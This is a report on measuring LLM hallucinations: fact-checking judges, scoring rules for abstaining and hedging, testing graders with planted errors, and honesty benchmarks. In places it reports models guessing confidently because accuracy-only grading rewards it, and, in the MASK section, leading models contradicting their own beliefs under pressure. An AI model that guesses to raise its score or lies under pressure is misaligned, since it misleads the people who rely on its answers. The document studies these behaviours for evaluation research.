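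A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. A claim fails if a source supports only part of it, or if its citation has a wrong detail or is too vague to identify one source. The judge rejected a citation to a real physics article because the answer gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record lists 637–645.

Coding answers get a simpler check. GPT-5 mini, with web search, reads the whole answer and looks for packages, installation commands or functions that don't exist. The answer fails if it contains even one.

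### How often the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. The work took them around ten hours. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the students' consensus and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
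| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All the judges did well at confirming that a source exists. Checking what the source says was harder, and HalluHard's judge did best at this. That judge took about as long as the OpenAI model and cost about a third as much.

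The sample is too small to rank the judges with confidence. On content, HalluHard's judge agreed with the students on six or seven more claims than SAFE did and about four more than the OpenAI model did, and all the claims came from ten answers in one field. Most of the models Fan and colleagues later tested had most of their claims in this field fail, so even a judge that rejected everything might have agreed with the students fairly often.

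Splitting answers into claims caused few problems. The judge's extractor produced 128 claims, missed none that the students had found, and included only one that it should have left out. It also found three valid claims that both students had missed.

A person also reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. The reviewer was asked whether the judge's decision was right, which may have raised agreement. Seeing GPT-4o's labels first may have had the same effect on Thakur and colleagues' raters.

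The judge wrongly rejected some claims and wrongly accepted others. It rejected a citation to a real US appeals court decision because its searches couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. It also accepted a broad rule about puns in trademarks, attributed to a ruling on the name "Fish-Fri", but the reviewer found that the ruling didn't state any such rule. The students also disagreed with each other about what counts as support. One wanted a claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted a clear paraphrase. A more precise definition of "supported" might remove this kind of disagreement, but better search won't.

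### The first HalluHard results

The models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The first three columns give the share of claims that failed, and the last column gives the share of whole answers that failed.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
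| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Fan and colleagues average the rates across the four fields. Opus with search ranks first at 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking with search ranks second at 38.2%. This average mixes claim-level and response-level rates. Excluding the coding field barely changes Opus's average, which becomes 30.6%, but raises GPT-5.2's to 45.7%.

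Search mainly helped the models cite sources that exist. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4% and Opus's from 38.6% to 7.0%. Content failures remained much more common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus. These rates include claims with bad references, because the judge is instructed to fail a claim's content whenever its reference fails. Excluding those cases, about 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and 22% of Opus's cited a real source that did not fully support them.

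The gap between the two models may reflect their choice of sources as much as their accuracy. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that cites an encyclopedia can check its claim more easily and will probably score better on this test, even if a paper would have been a better source.

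Failure rates also rose in later answers within a conversation in every field except coding, and between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. More reasoning did not always help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers invented by the researchers, but tended to guess about obscure ones that exist. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains just enough about real but obscure subjects to encourage a guess. If so, a model is more likely to guess about someone like Marrack than about a fictional person. Claims about her are also harder for a search judge to check than claims about well-known people, because there are fewer pages to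 find.

### A slower checker for research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers another difficult kind of text, the long research reports that AI agents compile from many sources. Its checker, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report to understand each claim in context. It then runs several different searches, has a model summarise the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence still isn't enough and there is budget left, it searches again.

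The researchers tested it on 621 sentences from 15 reports, in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it lacked support. The checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1 unless marked otherwise. The share of unsupported sentences caught is an estimate based on the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Cost per sentence |
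|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 80% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | About 77% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | About 77% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | About 57% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | About 80% | Not given |

DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 27.5 points higher than SAFE's, entirely because it accepted sentences that SAFE had wrongly rejected. It didn't catch more of the unsupported sentences. According to Huang and colleagues, checkers that rely on snippets often label a sentence "unsupported" when their search fails. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking, instead accepted nearly everything, often merely because a source was on the same topic.

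By the earlier formula, SAFE and GPT-Researcher would each shrink a true difference between two models to about a fifth of its size, while DeepFact-Eval would preserve nearly two-thirds of it. SAFE would also greatly overstate the share of unsupported sentences. Excluding the errors that the researchers had planted, 27% of sentences were unsupported. With the rates in the table, SAFE would report about 65% and DeepFact-Eval about 29%.

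Checking ten related sentences at a time cuts the cost by more than four-fifths, but accuracy falls by seven points and the estimated share of unsupported sentences caught falls by about 20 points. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, but the second drop matters a good deal to anyone using the checker to find errors.

The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval somewhat. Experts labelled the sentences, then revised their labels over three rounds after seeing a checker's verdicts and evidence. DeepFact-Eval was that checker in two of the rounds, and SAFE was not used in any. However, 143 of the sentences had known answers that didn't depend on those revisions, and no other checker scored higher than DeepFact-Eval on them. Its lead is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than 27.5 points.

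It also did well on two older sets of claims that it had not helped label, with 84.6% accuracy on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. The researchers reviewed its disagreements with the original labels, attributed many of them to labeling errors, and raised their accuracy estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. These higher estimates may be too high because the review, like the one of SAFE, covered only disagreements.

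### "Unsupported" doesn't mean "false"

Huang and colleagues label contradicted and inconclusive claims separately but, like Song and colleagues, merge them into "unsupported" for scoring. HalluHard has no separate category for false claims, so it counts a correct date with an invented citation as a hallucination.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models each make 1,000 claims about well-known people, and 5% of Model A's claims are false, compared with 2.5% of Model B's. The judge finds a supporting page for 80% of the true claims and contradicting evidence for 60% of the false ones. It never marks a false claim as supported. In the last row, Model A writes about obscure people and 5% of its claims are still false, but the judge finds support for only half of the true claims and contradicting evidence for only 30% of the false ones.

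| Answers | Actually false | Contradicted | No evidence either way | Reported as "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, well-known people | 5% | 3% | 21% | 24% |
| Model B, well-known people | 2.5% | 1.5% | 20.5% | 22% |
| Model A, obscure people | 5% | 1.5% | 51% | 52.5% |

Model B makes half as many errors as Model A, but its "unsupported" rate is only two points lower. For Model A, that rate more than doubles when it writes about obscure people, even though it is no less accurate about them. In each row, most of the claims the judge reports as unsupported are true.

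Counting only contradicted claims as errors would be too lenient, because it would miss many invented details. If a model invents a handbook and attributes it to Marrack, no web page is likely to say that she didn't write it. A wrong birth year is easier to contradict because a page may give the right one. Failing unsupported claims is also reasonable in a legal brief or a medical summary, where the reader needs a source as well as a correct statement.

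If the judge's labels are right, the error rate lies between the contradicted share of claims and the unsupported share, so reporting the two separately would give a range. In Song and colleagues' check of 320 claims, that range runs from 3% to 45%, which is too wide to be much use. Researchers could narrow it by having people thoroughly investigate a random sample of the claims without evidence.

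### What more searching can't settle

A judge can find a page that supports a claim and still be wrong if the page is wrong or out of date. A judge that checks only whether a cited source supports a claim would pass the claim that Tokyo held the latest Summer Olympics if it cited an article from 2022. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to judging research reports by their citations, since a cited study may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Citation checks also ignore claims without citations, so HalluHard's judge wouldn't count a wrong birth year stated without a source.

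Looking beyond the cited source helps if better sources are available. But if 20 websites have copied the same misprint of Marrack's birth year, a wider search will mostly find more copies. The judge would have to recognize that they aren't independent and give more weight to a birth record than to all 20 pages. Overall accuracy figures don't show how often judges manage this.

Good sources can also conflict. Suppose an obituary gives the year as 1894 and a parish register gives it as 1889. A judge that must answer "supported" or "unsupported" has to choose between them, and its verdict doesn't show that they disagree. A more useful judge would report both dates and their sources. A person could then decide whether the record is clear enough to count the claim as an error.

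Some true claims aren't on any web page. The only record of Marrack's handbook might be a printed catalogue that nobody has put online. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in science, where their checker can review the literature but can't run an experiment when the literature has no answer or conflicting ones. In other cases, a page may exist but the judge can't open it. HalluHard instructs its judge not to count a hallucination when a technical problem blocks access to the source, so errors can go uncounted. Fan and colleagues left Gemini with search out of their results because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

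Thorough checking is also expensive. At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost $11.60 for the ten claims in the Marrack biography and $232 for a report with 200 claims. Testing a model on 1,000 biographies of that length would cost $11,600. Running SAFE first and sending only the claims it rejects to DeepFact-Eval would save about a third of the cost, if both performed as they did on the research reports. But about a fifth of the unsupported claims would never reach DeepFact-Eval, because SAFE would wrongly accept them.

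## How should a score treat certainty, hedging and silence?

Even a grader that never makes a mistake needs a rule for turning verdicts into points, and that rule determines whether guessing raises a model's average score. Suppose a question about Odile Marrack's birth year is worth one point for "1889" and zero for any other reply, including "1894" and "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

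Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

Scoring only accuracy can make a less reliable model look better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

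### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, so the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

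L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model is 60% confident of Marrack's birth year, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0.

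Tests award these points differently. The rules below all use a 75% threshold, and the last follows the formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

| Rule | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Smaller reward and penalty | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

The right threshold depends on the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym expansion matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Using the same penalty for every question can't reflect that difference.

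### Should the model know the rule?

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points per error, so a product should answer only when it is more than 80% confident, but it doesn't tell the products this rule. The test therefore measures how they behave for ordinary users, who rarely state a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues prefer to put the rule in the prompt, because a model can then guess when the penalty for errors is low and hold back when it is high.

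*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this with four models from 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question with and without a safeguard, which had the model write two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The paper's table shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy only | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
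|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Adding a penalty reverses that incentive, because the safeguard then helps every model, whether or not the prompt states the rule. Stating the rule also raised all four models' scores when they ran without the safeguard.

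They still guessed too much. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

A model that abstains more may also be reacting to the wording of the prompt instead of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

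The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon showed them a candidate answer and told them the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better, and the four in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose. *I-CALM* (2026) also states payoffs in the prompt and, according to Moon, found that the reward for abstaining mattered far more than the penalty for errors.

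### How AA-Omniscience counts errors and abstentions

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

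A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The test reports three measures:

- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- Accuracy = correct / all questions
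- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate can be high even if the model makes few errors overall.

In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. The current version, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops earlier questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, shared by versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

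Fable's two figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). It fails to give a correct answer on 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. That rate is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it does not mean that more than half of its answers were wrong.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 9. If it learns the answers to four of the questions it declined and nothing else changes, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/17 (71%). Its net score rises from 67 to 71, which describes the change more fairly.

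This affects the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, accuracy contributes 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. With those weights, the improved model would earn about 9.8 index points from this test, down from 10.0.

A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that never answered would have 0%. The net score has a milder version of this problem. A model that always abstained would score zero. That would have ranked fourth in 2025 but would be far behind the leaders now.

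In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results in which accuracy and hallucination rate ranked two models differently. On the older version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Fable 5.1 therefore got about 23.8% of all the questions wrong and Fable 5 about 22.0%. Subtracting these from accuracy gives both models a net score of about 43.4.

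All of these figures come from short questions with exact answers. Each question makes clear which fact is required, and the model can decline to give it. When someone asks for a biography without specifically requesting a birth year, the model can state the year, hedge it or leave it out without anyone noticing a refusal.

### Scoring a doubtful year in a biography

One option is to apply the threshold to the whole biography, using the strict rule. With a 75% threshold, a model should write ten claims only if it is more than 75% sure that all ten are right. If errors are independent, it needs to be about 97% sure of each claim. One doubtful year would be reason enough to refuse the whole request, although leaving out the year would serve the reader better.

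Applying the penalty to each claim avoids this. The original biography has eight correct claims and two false ones, so with a penalty of 3 it scores 8 − 6 = 2. Leaving out the wrong year raises the score to 5, even though the birthplace is still wrong.

But this rule doesn't cover hedged answers such as "she was probably born in 1894". Grading the hedge as an answer gives the model the same score as a confident claim, while grading it as an abstention lets the model avoid every penalty by adding "probably". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't handle phrases such as "I would guess".

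A graded rule can reward the right amount of doubt. Let q be the confidence that the wording expresses, from 0 to 1. A true claim earns 2q − q², and a false one earns −q². If the claim's real chance of being right is p, the expected score is:

2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the score otherwise, so the model scores highest by expressing exactly as much confidence as it should have. This gives the same incentive as the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. Statisticians call such rules "proper", and Moon notes that they are mixtures of the threshold rules described above.

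The table treats a flat statement as 100% confidence, "probably" as 70% and silence as 0%. The birthplace stays wrong throughout.

| Birth year given | Precision | Penalty of 3 | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1894" | 80% | 2 | 6.00 |
| "Probably 1894" | 80% | 2 if an answer, 5 if an abstention | 6.51 |
| None | 89% | 5 | 7.00 |
| "Probably 1889" | 90% | 6 if an answer, 5 if an abstention | 7.91 |
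| "1889" | 90% | 6 | 8.00 |

Precision is the same for the firm wrong year and the hedged one. The graded rule scores them differently, and its penalty for unnecessary doubt about the correct year is very small. But its penalty for a firm error is only 1, which may be too low for medical advice. A grader can raise that penalty by giving more weight to the high thresholds in the mixture.

The rule still gives zero to both silence and "I couldn't establish her birth year". The second is more useful because it tells the reader what to look up. A model can also be less specific, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of saying "sometime in autumn" instead of guessing "September 30". "Born in the late nineteenth century" is true of Marrack and needs no hedge, but a reader who wanted the year has learned little.

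### From wording to a probability

The graded rule works only if the grader can turn wording into a number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one way to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a list of expressions ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Three smaller models read sentences containing these expressions and rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether it was true. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings for each expression to capture both their average and how widely they vary.

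The spread matters because the penalty for a hedged error depends on how the reader interprets the hedge. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 80%, the false claim "probably 1894" receives a penalty of 0.36 points on the first reading and 0.64 on the second. Asking models for percentages would remove this uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues warn that it can produce sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

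Once each claim has a confidence figure, a grader can check calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. For long answers, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model give a confidence figure for each claim and compares it with a label for whether the claim is correct.

Suppose a model makes 100 flat claims, of which 90 are true, and 20 claims with "probably", of which 14 are true. If "probably" means 70%, the hedged claims are perfectly calibrated, since 14 out of 20 is 70%. If a flat claim means 100%, the flat claims are ten points too confident. Weighted by the number of claims, the average gap is 100/120 × 10, or about 8.3 points. This measure needs many claims, because nobody can tell from one biography whether "probably" was the right word for a claim that turned out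 to be false.

Confidence scores can be useful even when they are badly calibrated. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found that dropping low-confidence claims and rebuilding the answer from the rest made it considerably more accurate. Its scores rank claims well but aren't reliable probabilities, so a claim scored 0.75 doesn't necessarily have a 75% chance of being true. To apply a penalty of 3 correctly, someone would first have to adjust the scores against claims with known answers.

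Such an adjustment may not carry over to other questions. Moon asked models to rate their own answers, adjusted the ratings using labelled examples, and let a simple program decide when to abstain. The program clearly beat the models' own decisions at a 50% threshold when the labels came from the test questions. When Moon fitted the adjustment on general trivia and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program did worse at a 75% threshold than a prompt that simply offered "I abstain". A biography of Marrack would pose the same difficulty.

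### Hedging everything, or saying little

A model could put "probably" in front of every claim. This would make its answers much less useful, because the reader couldn't tell a doubtful claim, such as the year of an event, from a well-documented one, such as a person's career. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do this, by expressing 80% confidence in every claim when 80% of them are true.

The graded rule does better, as four versions of the Marrack biography show.

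| Version | Graded score |
|---|---|
| All ten claims stated flatly | 6.00 |
| "Probably" on all ten | 6.30 |
| "Probably" on the two false claims only | 7.02 |
| The two false claims left out | 8.00 |

Hedging every claim scores slightly higher than false certainty, which is reasonable, but expressing doubt only about the claims that warrant it scores much higher. An answer that expresses the same level of confidence in all ten claims cannot score above 6.40.

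Other scoring rules leave different loopholes. *VB* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, avoids giving a wrong answer a good score just because the model expressed little confidence in it. Under its rule, a right answer earns the stated confidence, a wrong one earns nothing, and an abstention earns 0.25. On average, a model scores best by abstaining when its chance of being right is below 25%, and by claiming full confidence when its chance is higher. With a 40% chance, for example, its expected score is 0.16 if it states 40% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%.

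A model can also protect its score by saying very little. Graders usually counter this by rewarding coverage, as *Only Say What You Know* does with F1@K. Adding up points per claim has a similar effect, because a biography with one safe claim scores only 1. But it also rewards padding, since three trivial true claims cancel out one wrong birth year if the penalty is 3. Graders can limit this by awarding points only for relevant facts on a list drawn up in advance, while still penalizing every false claim. They could also use the list to check whether a model has left out something the user plainly wanted.

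These counters measure what the model writes. To check whether it decides sensibly when to answer, Moon recommends reporting how often it abstains, whether it abstains more as the threshold rises, and which questions it answers. A high abstention rate alone could come from a model that declines questions at random.

### When is a wrong detail dishonest?

A penalty for confident errors is the same for an honest mistake and a lie. To tell them apart, a grader needs evidence of how the model would have answered under other conditions. For example, if the biography gives Marrack's birth year as 1894, the grader could ask for the year several times in separate, neutral conversations.

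| Answers to the neutral question | Likely explanation for "1894" |
|---|---|
| 1894 every time | A mistaken belief, honestly stated |
| 1889, 1891, 1902 | A guess stated as fact |
| 1889 every time | A lie, or a failure to use what the model knows |

A guess stated as fact fails on honesty, but it isn't a lie.

The MASK benchmark, from Ren and colleagues, tests for lies by comparing a model's neutral answers with what it writes under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 hand-picked examples in six groups. Some give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact or hide something in its instructions. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, write disinformation, or stand by an earlier false statement.

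For example, a museum in Plymouth might ask for publicity that presents Marrack as a local woman. If the model gives "Falmouth" whenever someone asks neutrally but writes "Plymouth" in the publicity, it has contradicted its apparent belief to suit the request. Ren and colleagues found that leading models often contradicted their apparent beliefs under pressure, even though most scored well on tests of truthfulness. They argue that many tests described as measuring honesty measure accuracy instead.

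Unlike MASK's prompts, an ordinary request for a biography doesn't pressure a model to lie. A good MASK score is therefore weak evidence that a model won't state an invented date without hedging, because a model could never lie under pressure and still guess when it lacks the information.

### Right in a short answer, wrong in a long one

A model may also know a fact and still get it wrong in a long answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using 600 Wikipedia topics, half among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. For each topic, they asked five factual questions separately, then together in one long request. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers against references. It agreed with a human marker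 on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts received the same mark in both versions. The answers were less consistent than this suggests, because two wrong answers count as a match even if they differ. For example, if the right answer is "264 to 241 BCE", then "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" count as a match because both are wrong. For every model, more facts were wrong both times than right both times.

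The remaining quarter or so were right in one version and wrong in the other, and usually the short answer was the right one. A good score on short questions, such as those in AA-Omniscience, can therefore overstate a model's accuracy when the same facts come up in a longer answer.

Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that handling several requests at once makes it harder for a model to retrieve each fact. The order of the questions may explain part of the fall, because a question writer may start with an article's best-known facts. Comparing the accuracy of short answers to the first and fifth questions would show how much of the fall the order explains.

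They also found that correct facts and errors came in streaks. The chance that the next fact was correct was 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three errors in a row. They see this as errors leading to more errors. But a run of correct facts also suggests that the topic is familiar, and the mix of famous and obscure topics would produce streaks even if no fact affected the next.

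The researchers looked for a cause inside the models by switching off individual components in four small Qwen models and recording which ones mattered for each answer, using 240 facts. The components that mattered for the two answers overlapped slightly more when the model got the fact right both times than when it got it right only once (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 is complete overlap). A simple statistical model using several such measures could tell the two groups of facts apart about three-quarters of the time. This suggests that the same fact can depend on somewhat different processing in a long answer, though it doesn't identify which difference causes the error.

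None of this shows that the models were lying. The requests gave them no reason to deceive, and one correct short answer doesn't prove a settled belief. The model might have guessed, or might answer differently if the question were reworded. Repeating the neutral question, as Ren and colleagues do, gives better evidence, but only that the model answers consistently.

A grader could use this to check long answers in practice, for example by turning each claim in the Marrack biography into a short question and asking the model each question five times, for a total of 50 questions. If the birth year keeps changing, the model had no grounds for stating "1894" flatly, and the grader can tell this without knowing the correct year. But the check would miss an error the model learned from its training data, such as a widely copied misprint.

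## How can a grader itself be tested?

Every score described so far depends on how many errors the grader catches, so the grader needs testing too. The usual test compares its verdicts with human labels. But people also miss errors, and the test then rewards a grader for missing the same ones.

Suppose 1,000 claims contain 50 errors and the human labels record only 25 of them. A grader that finds all 50 will appear to have raised 25 false alarms, while one that finds only the 25 labeled errors will appear perfect.

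Some published test sets contain faulty labels. Huang and colleagues looked at cases where their DeepFact-Eval checker disagreed with older human labels. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, the abstract didn't support the label in 12 of 29 disagreements. One claim labelled true was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the abstract reported only that there was no convincing link with common variants of the gene. In ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, experts relabelled 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with the checker on 28.

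Adding a second annotator only partly helps. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that people working slightly outside their specialism often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to put known mistakes into a text and count how many the grader finds. The tester starts with text that has passed a careful check, changes one detail and records the change. In a biography of Odile Marrack, for example, the tester might change "She patented the gate in 1927" to "She patented the gate in 1925". The grader then checks this biography along with others, with no indication of which ones were changed. The tester measures the grader's sensitivity on the changed details and its specificity on the untouched claims. If the grader finds 60 of 100 planted errors, its estimated sensitivity is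 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

An error planted in an answer to test a grader has to be plausible and consistent with the rest of the text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an inconsistent one, which a reader could spot without knowing any history. A model moved the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, but left in the statement that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2".

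The original text should also be free of serious errors, because a grader that reported a real mistake instead of the planted one would be marked wrong. Partly for this reason, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS* from papers that had passed peer review at a machine-learning conference. They chose papers posted after January 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 then rewrote passages so that each paper's evidence no longer supported one of its main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits.

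The models had to point to the altered passage, so a vague complaint received no credit. GPT-5 did best, finding 19.2% of the 713 errors within three guesses and 39.1% within ten. The models tested date from 2025, and a flawed scientific argument is harder to find than a wrong date.

### Testing experts in their own fields

Huang and colleagues used planted errors to test people. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, who had each published at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in their field. Each expert wrote six research questions, and AI research agents answered them with long reports. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts, so the results may depend a good deal on who they were.

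The experts labelled about 40 sentences per report, chosen because they were important or looked likely to be wrong. Among these the researchers hid 143 test sentences with known answers. In 120 of them they had planted an error, modelled on mistakes that research agents had made in a pilot study:

- Wrong source: the altered sentence swapped two studies, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
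- Wrong analysis: "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene) became one in every 300.
- Overgeneralisation: a study had found that perseverance was one of several factors in language learners' listening scores, and the altered sentence called it the primary factor.

The other 23 were narrow statements with citations, which a model and then a person had checked against the source. The experts knew there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them. Without help from a model, they labelled 60.8% of the test sentences correctly.

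The experts judged 87 of the 143 test sentences correctly, or 61%. Because 120 of the sentences contained planted errors, this score mainly reflects how well the experts caught errors, and an expert who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The experts caught between 64 of the errors (53%), if they also got all 23 correct sentences right, and 87 (73%), if they got none of those right. The lower figure is probably closer, since the researchers had chosen correct sentences that were easy to confirm.

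The result doesn't mean that 39% of the experts' other labels were wrong. About 27% of the ordinary sentences were unsupported. If the experts caught 53% of those and accepted every supported sentence, about 87% of their labels on ordinary sentences would be right, even though they missed nearly half of the errors.

### Letting experts rule on disputes

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure that they call audit-then-score:

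1. A model checks every sentence and gives a verdict with its evidence.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the model submits its case.
3. An expert compares this case with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the model's evidence is better.
4. The researchers score the model against the revised labels.

There were three rounds, with increasingly capable models. The first used SmolAgents, a general research agent, and the other two used versions of DeepFact-Eval. The experts' accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 80.4%, then 86.0%, then 90.9%. By the end, the experts must have caught at least 89% of the planted errors.

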